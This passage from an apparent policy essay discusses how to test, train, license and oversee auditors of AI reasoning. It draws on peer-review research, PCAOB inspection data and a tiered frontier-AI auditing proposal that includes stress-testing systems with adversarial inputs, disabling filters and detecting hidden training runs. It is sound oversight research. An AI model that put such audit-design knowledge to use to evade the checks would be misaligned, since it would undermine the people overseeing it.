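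An overall score can also hide a weakness. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, found that the BMJ's reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, where researchers don't assign patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the paper noticed it. They were worse at noticing errors about the study's context. A candidate could score 70% by finding every arithmetic slip and no omissions, so the examiner should report results separately for each kind of error.

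The confidence ratings measure calibration, or whether candidates are right as often as they expect to be. A well-calibrated candidate who gives 50 verdicts with 90% confidence gets about 45 of them right. Calibration matters because the client has to decide how much to rely on the verdict, and the auditor has to know when to call in someone else.

An examiner can score calibration by squaring the gap between the candidate's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A candidate who is right 70% of the time but always claims 90% confidence averages 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. Claiming 70% instead would lower the candidate's average to 0.21.

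Working with AI can change a person's calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people judged how likely images were to show a particular kind of cell. They first received the right answer after each judgement, then saw an AI system's predictions, and finally worked without feedback or predictions. The AI system was too cautious in its probabilities, yet it improved people's calibration. An overconfident assistant might worsen it, so examiners should measure calibration both with and without AI help.

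The test needs practical parts for the remaining skills. Candidates could receive an AI assistant's report that contains an invented finding and leaves out a real one. They could also get an hour with the system itself to find an input that changes its conclusion when it shouldn't. At least one argument should contain ten defensible choices that all favor the same conclusion. Candidates would also write an opinion on an argument with incomplete supporting records, and the examiner would check whether they noted the gaps.

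### Building and renewing the test

Planted errors are convenient, but a model's own mistakes are more realistic. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematical experts marked every step of AI-written solutions as correct or incorrect. They found that models usually begin well and go wrong after a few steps. The set contains 200 proofs and took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per proof. At that rate, labelling a set of 80 arguments would take about 200 hours.

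AI systems can help find the errors, but people have to confirm them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 results that an AI judge had flagged as errors. In at least three, the judge had flagged the AI's proof only because it omitted a case that a longer human proof covered. The theorem didn't require that case, so the proofs were correct.

The experts also checked 18 of 371 proofs that the judge had classed as sound but different from the human version. Even if the judge was right about all 18, its error rate on such proofs could still be as high as about 15%. This uncertainty is a particular problem for the supposedly sound arguments in an entry test, because an unnoticed fault in one would make the answer key wrong, like the key used to mark down a physics model's correct answers.

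Tests go out of date as models improve. The errors in *Hard2Verify* came from the leading models of 2025, and by late 2026 models were proving research-level theorems. An auditor who can spot the older models' mistakes may rarely meet them and may miss the subtler ones that remain. Questions also leak, and candidates learn to recognise them. Examiners should add arguments from current models at least once a year, keep some old ones secret to compare scores between years, and require auditors to retake the test.

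### Whether training improves error detection

The research on training journal reviewers is discouraging. Cochrane's 2023 review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, found ten trials of training, only one of which measured how many errors reviewers detected. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane had little confidence in most of the evidence.

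The BMJ's training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, according to a summary from ASAPbio, which promotes open peer review. Rejection was reasonable for papers with nine major errors, but the reviewers received no sound papers for comparison, so the training may have made them better at finding errors, more suspicious or both.

Practice with detailed feedback might work better, but few of these trials tested it. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports. In two of the comparisons, the feedback was a copy of the editor's rating of the review. A reviewer who learns only that their review scored 3 out of 5 doesn't know which errors they missed. After each practice argument, an AI reasoning auditor could instead see which faults they missed and work out why. *Hard2Verify*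 trained its annotators in a similar way, with pilot rounds and discussion, but the published account doesn't report how much they improved.

Some kinds of error also seem easier to teach people to find than others. *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts* tested English students before and after a one-semester writing course that trained them to review each other's work. The students got better at finding local faults and marked far fewer correct passages as wrong, but they didn't get better at finding problems in the text as a whole. If auditors are similar, a course could teach them to catch a bad calculation much sooner than it could teach them to notice that an argument answers the wrong question.

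Training would have to continue after the entry test. The benefit of the BMJ's training didn't last, and *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* suggests repeated sessions or a longer course. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers get worse over time, so experience alone is a poor substitute for regular testing. It also suggests that people may start training too late, after their habits have formed.

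### Specialists in reasoning or domain experts

If the ability to find faults in arguments carries over easily between subjects, a new profession could train specialists in reasoning and send them wherever companies use AI arguments. Otherwise, it would make more sense to train actuaries, doctors and lawyers to audit AI arguments in their own fields.

The specialists have a reasonable case. An auditor can plant a hint, draw a sample or look for one-sided choices the same way in insurance as in medicine. Someone who audits every week also stays in practice, while an actuary who audits twice a year may lose the skill, as the BMJ's reviewers did. An outsider is also less likely to share a profession's mistakes, such as the assumption about dropped policies that misled long-term care insurers for years.

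The best evidence for using domain experts comes from Owhoso and colleagues, whose auditors were effective at finding errors in the industry they specialised in, but not outside it. All were professional auditors, so their general training wasn't enough to make them effective in other industries. The study concerned company accounts, and AI arguments may differ, but AI reasoning auditors would probably face a similar problem.

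A reasoning specialist with no domain knowledge would be a little like Lean's kernel, which catches invalid steps but accepts false premises. Unlike the kernel, the specialist would know to question the settlement pace at step 17, but might not know that a backlog can make payments look low, or whom to ask about it.

For a single important argument, a domain expert with added training should lead the audit and sign the opinion. A reasoning specialist should read the argument separately, test the system and check the work of any AI assistants. The roles should reverse when the client wants to know a system's error rate or whether its traces are faithful, because answering those questions depends mostly on sampling and experiments. The specialist would still need domain experts to judge the sampled arguments.

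A fairly simple experiment could test this division of work. Researchers could give actuaries and reasoning specialists the same set of arguments about reserves, some with planted errors and some sound, then do the same with arguments about drug trials. If the actuaries did better on reserves but lost their advantage on drugs, that advantage would come mostly from domain knowledge. If the specialists matched the actuaries on reserves and beat them on drugs, a general profession would look much more promising.

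## The institutions the cases call for, and how many auditors

A skilled auditor can still be useless to the insurer's customers if the insurer withholds the transcript, or if the auditor expects to lose the client after an unwelcome verdict. The table compares how the cases deal with these problems. It also includes the auditors of US public companies because their regulator, the PCAOB, publishes how often their work is deficient.

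| Case | Who sets the standard | Who admits practitioners | Who provides access to records | Who pays | Who inspects the reviewers | Who bears liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into OpenAI's agents | Nobody; the two sides agreed on questions | OpenAI invited them | OpenAI, by consent | No fee, but OpenAI gave credits | Nobody | No special rule |
| US bank validators | Federal supervisors, in guidance | Each bank | The bank; vendors often explain little | The bank | Bank examiners | The bank |
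| US appointed actuaries | Actuarial Standards Board | Professional bodies, by examination and experience | The insurer; the actuary can decline to give an opinion | The insurer | A disciplinary board, after complaints | The actuary, to the insurer and the regulator |
| US rating agencies | Each agency, within SEC rules | The SEC registers firms, not analysts | The borrower | Usually the borrower | SEC staff, every year | The agency |
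| Auditors of US public companies | PCAOB | States license people; the PCAOB registers firms | The company; the auditor can refuse a clean opinion | The company | PCAOB | The audit firm |
| UK certifiers of AI management | ISO | UKAS accredits firms | The client | The client | UKAS | No special rule |
| Illinois auditors of AI developers | The Act names no standard | The developer picks a competent firm | The developer, as the Act requires | The developer | Nobody | The Act penalises only developers |
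| California's AI auditors | Each auditor, until recognised standards exist | A state agency | The company; registered auditors must report gaps | The company | The state agency | The auditor can lose its status |

Mathematics needs fewer institutions, so it isn't in the table. Once a proof is public, anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check.

### Where the cases disagree

The cases are most alike in their funding, since the party under review usually pays or employs the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI for high-stakes work, or the whole industry through a levy. They found little evidence on which works best and recommend none of them yet, but they think insurers have strong reasons to want the risk assessed accurately. A reinsurer could pay for the audit of the reserve argument because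 it shares the cost when claims run high, but it could also use a pessimistic verdict to charge more.

Some systems license individuals and others license firms. A firm's licence is of little use to an insurer if the person who reads step 17 of the AI's reasoning has never worked on motor claims. But a personal qualification doesn't stop an employer from allowing only two hours for an audit. The profession would need a test for individuals and rules for firms on time, records and conflicts of interest.

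The cases also differ on whether an inspector may judge the substance of the work. The SEC's staff can't object that a credit rating is wrong, but the PCAOB can find that an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. An inspector of AI reasoning auditors needs the PCAOB's power to judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

Access depends on the reviewer's position. A bank's validators have it because they work there, METR's investigators needed OpenAI's consent, and Illinois gives auditors a right to it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors follow financial auditing and draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This fallback would work for the insurer only if someone, such as the regulator, required a clean report.

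### The frontier auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues make the most complete attempt to design these institutions as a set. Their four levels of assurance apply to AI developers. A developer might claim that its new model can't reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack, and that it released the model only after it passed its tests.

At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system. They query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and can switch off the filters that block some requests. They might report that they found no evidence of the dangerous ability they looked for. They would mostly take the company's word for how it trained the model and how it decided to release it.

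A second-level audit takes months. The auditors also see part of the model's internal workings, samples of its logs, records of past incidents and the documents used in the release decision. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could catch a company that reported only its best results, but not one that was hiding a second model.

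Audits at the third level last for years. Auditors can examine any system or decision, read relevant internal messages and monitor changes as they happen. They also track the company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as unexplained use. At the fourth level, auditors assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them. This level adds surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, several independently chosen teams and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

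They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the upper two. They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected the second level to be feasible by mid-2026, and the upper two possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

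The inquiry into OpenAI's agents doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it used the interviews and internal records of the second level in less time than the first level allows. Levels for reasoning audits could instead depend on what the auditor received: the written steps alone, the steps and the trace, the full transcript, or the transcript and the ability to rerun the system. An insurer's board that saw "steps alone" on a report would know that nobody had checked whether the calculations matched the text.

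The first condition Brundage and colleagues attach to their proposal is oversight of the auditors. Their "auditor of auditors" would be a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB. It could fine auditors, and its standards would take effect only after government approval. It could test an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. To make the body harder to capture, the proposal would let several governments appoint and remove board members, and would give many of the seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

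Another condition is having enough auditors. They estimate that the specialist organisations assessing frontier AI safety had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had between 21 and 50, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. The proposal would add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity to its tiered certificates, and give extra training to academics who could audit part-time. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor. These are sensible ways to grow quickly, though many of the academics may hope for jobs at the companies they would audit.

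Liability is the hardest condition to get right. An auditor who earns $1 million from an audit can't cover a billion-dollar loss, and might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. A developer might also sue over an honest but damaging report. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor responsible for harm. The model law for US actuaries offers a compromise by limiting who can sue over an honest mistake but not over fraud. A similar rule for AI auditors would keep some of the legal pressure that makes actuaries careful.

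They also argue that an audit of a company that uses AI is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. That is right for an audit of a system's general behavior, but too strict for an audit of a single argument. An actuary can compare the settlement pace with the claims department's records no matter who built the model, just as a proof checker can verify a proof from an unaudited model.

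### Public or private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors under public oversight. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues give governments a larger role. They compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aircraft safety, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the evidence was secret or expensive to verify, and where a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence themselves.

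Choosing between public and private auditors involves a trade-off between independence and efficiency. A public body doesn't need the company's business, but it may be slow to hire and reorganise. An auditor chosen by the company can expand quickly but has a reason to be lenient. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit governance and security, and test models from the outside. Their study describes how existing systems divide the work but doesn't measure which divisions produce better audits, so it is suggestive evidence at most.

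Its logic still supports different auditors for developers and for companies like the insurer. There are few leading developers, their secrets are valuable, and a failure could harm people who never used their products, all of which favours public auditors. Private auditors are better suited to the thousands of companies that use AI for important decisions, because these companies have less sensitive records and need auditors who know many different trades.

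The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that either approach, if badly designed, could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Center thinks New York City's hiring law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A reasoning audit could go wrong in the same ways. For example, the insurer might buy a favourable report on the average cost of claims, use the report in court as evidence that it took care, and still be unable to pay its customers after a bad year.

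### What inspectors find in licensed auditors' work

Licensed accountants audit US public companies under detailed standards, and they can lose their licences. Congress decided this wasn't enough after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The law that followed created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

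Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor signed without enough suitable evidence for the opinion. Suppose a company reports $80 million of goods in twelve warehouses, and the auditor visits one and approves the figure. The inspectors would record a deficiency even if all the goods were there. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on the accounting firm Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are materially wrong. According to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) from the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry group, only one of 312 audits in the latest reviews of large firms led the company to restate its accounts, though some errors may not have surfaced yet.

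*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that the inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms in 2025 and found serious deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% in 2024. The rate was 8% for the four largest US firms, 32% for US firms outside the global networks with 100 or fewer public-company clients, and 58% for foreign firms outside those networks. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits. The deficient audits lacked enough evidence even though the people who signed them had passed examinations and faced penalties for poor work.

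The improvement is hard to interpret. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) puts the four largest firms' rate at 12% in 2020. It then rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, before falling to 20% and then 8%. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall at about 1 in 14,000. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The article suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient towards the largest firms, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process by which firms contest findings is secret.

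The other rates offer some evidence, though the published figures can't settle the question. Among US firms outside the global networks that are inspected annually by the PCAOB, the rate fell even further, from 52% to 18%. Favouritism towards the four largest firms wouldn't explain that, though general leniency might. But foreign members of the global networks did slightly worse than the year before, which general leniency wouldn't explain.

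The PCAOB is still operating, but it is weaker than it was. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of its board members. Ellis (2026) reports cuts of 9% to the PCAOB's budget and about 5% to its staff. Its disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and the penalties it imposed fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

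The PCAOB's new chair wants inspectors to draw on audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (April 2026). The board has also proposed dropping the requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. But it is expanding in other areas, and in November it created five enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence", according to Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*.

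A deficiency rate depends on how good the audits are and on how strict the inspectors are, so outsiders can't tell which has changed. An inspectorate could separate the two by giving AI reasoning auditors the same secret set of arguments each year, some sound and some with planted errors. The auditors' scores wouldn't depend on an inspector's leniency. If auditors kept finding 60% of the planted errors while the official deficiency rate fell by half, the public would have good reason to suspect that the inspectors had become more lenient.

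Inspection is also expensive. The PCAOB had revenue of $376.1 million in a year when it reviewed more than 880 audits, and staff made up 76% of its operating costs, according to Accounting Today. More than half of the staff costs went to registration and inspections. If the PCAOB's spending was close to its revenue, staff costs for registration and inspections were around $160,000 or more for each audit reviewed.

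### How many auditors

Nobody knows how many AI arguments will need an audit, but a simple formula shows which assumptions matter:

auditors needed = (audits a year × hours per audit ÷ productive hours per person) × (1 + share of second review)

Suppose each auditor has 1,400 productive hours a year after holidays, training and administration, and a second reviewer adds 20% to the work. If ten leading developers each need one audit of 3,000 hours, the work takes about 26 auditors. If 5,000 high-stakes uses of AI, such as setting an insurer's reserves, each need one audit of 400 hours, the work takes about 1,700. Fifteen of the largest US banks together employ roughly that many model validators.

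All of these inputs are guesses, though the developers' figure is the firmer of the two. At 3,000 hours, a $1 million audit costs about $333 an hour, which is plausible for specialists. At the same rate, a $5 million audit at the third level would take 15,000 hours, and ten such audits would need about 130 people. That is fewer than the few hundred people who already assess frontier AI, although they have other work.

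The figure for high-stakes uses is much less certain. Auditing 1,000 uses at 100 hours each would take 86 people, while auditing 20,000 at 400 hours each would take about 6,900, or eighty times as many. The share of work that gets a second review matters less. If a second auditor repeated all the work in the original estimate, the total would rise from 1,700 to about 2,900.

The number of uses is so uncertain partly because someone has to decide which arguments count as high-stakes. Auditing all three thousand of the insurer's yearly arguments for 30 hours each would take 77 people, which few insurers would pay for. Auditing only the 30 most important would take one person less than a year. The rule for which arguments need an audit therefore probably affects the size of the profession more than any improvement in auditing methods would.

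AI assistance could reduce the hours. Suppose 300 of the 400 hours go on reading, tracing sources and repeating calculations, and AI assistants cut that to 60. The other 100 hours, spent on interviews, judgement and writing the opinion, don't change, and the auditors need another 40 to check the assistants' work. The total falls to 200 hours per audit, which would take about 860 people. Even if the assistants cut the 60 hours to zero, each audit would still take 140 hours, and the work would need 600 people.

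The reduction in staff makes the auditors dependent on their AI assistants. If most auditors used the same model and it overlooked claims backlogs, thousands of audits could contain the same gap. If auditors discovered that the model was unreliable and had to go back to reading everything themselves, they would suddenly be about 860 people short. AI may also add work as fast as it reduces it, since companies can use it to produce more arguments. If the number of high-stakes uses doubled, the profession would need 1,700 people again.

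### Three ways to organise the work

One option is a new chartered profession, which some people in Britain want. It could give every auditor the same entry test, keep a public register and expel people who did poor work. Its members would also have less reason to defend the habits of actuaries or accountants. But an institute that qualified 200 people a year would need more than eight years to reach 1,700, and many of them would still lack the knowledge of motor claims or cancer drugs that the work requires.

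Existing professions could instead create a specialism. An actuary who signs opinions on motor reserves would need to learn to read a transcript, direct AI assistants and test a system by changing its inputs, and would then take the entry test. This is much faster than training someone from the beginning, and the actuary already has professional standards and legal duties. The weaknesses are shared blind spots, such as the one that affected long-term care insurance, and disciplinary boards that know little about AI. Bringing in a reasoning specialist from outside would help with the blind spots. The arrangement also would not work where no profession exists, as in judging whether a frontier model is dangerous.

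A public inspectorate could fill that gap by auditing the leading developers itself. It would need between 26 and 130 people on the figures above, and Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit on that scale. The inspectorate could also check the private auditors. Repeating half the work on 5% of the 5,000 other audits would take about 36 more people. The main risk is that a government can replace the inspectorate's leaders and cut its budget, as happened to the PCAOB. A levy fixed in law, board members chosen by several governments and published planted-error scores would make this harder to do quietly.

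For now, the best arrangement is probably for specialists within existing professions to audit companies that use AI, and for a public inspectorate to audit developers and check the specialists' work. Domain experts would then review arguments like the insurer's, and audits could start without waiting for a new institute.
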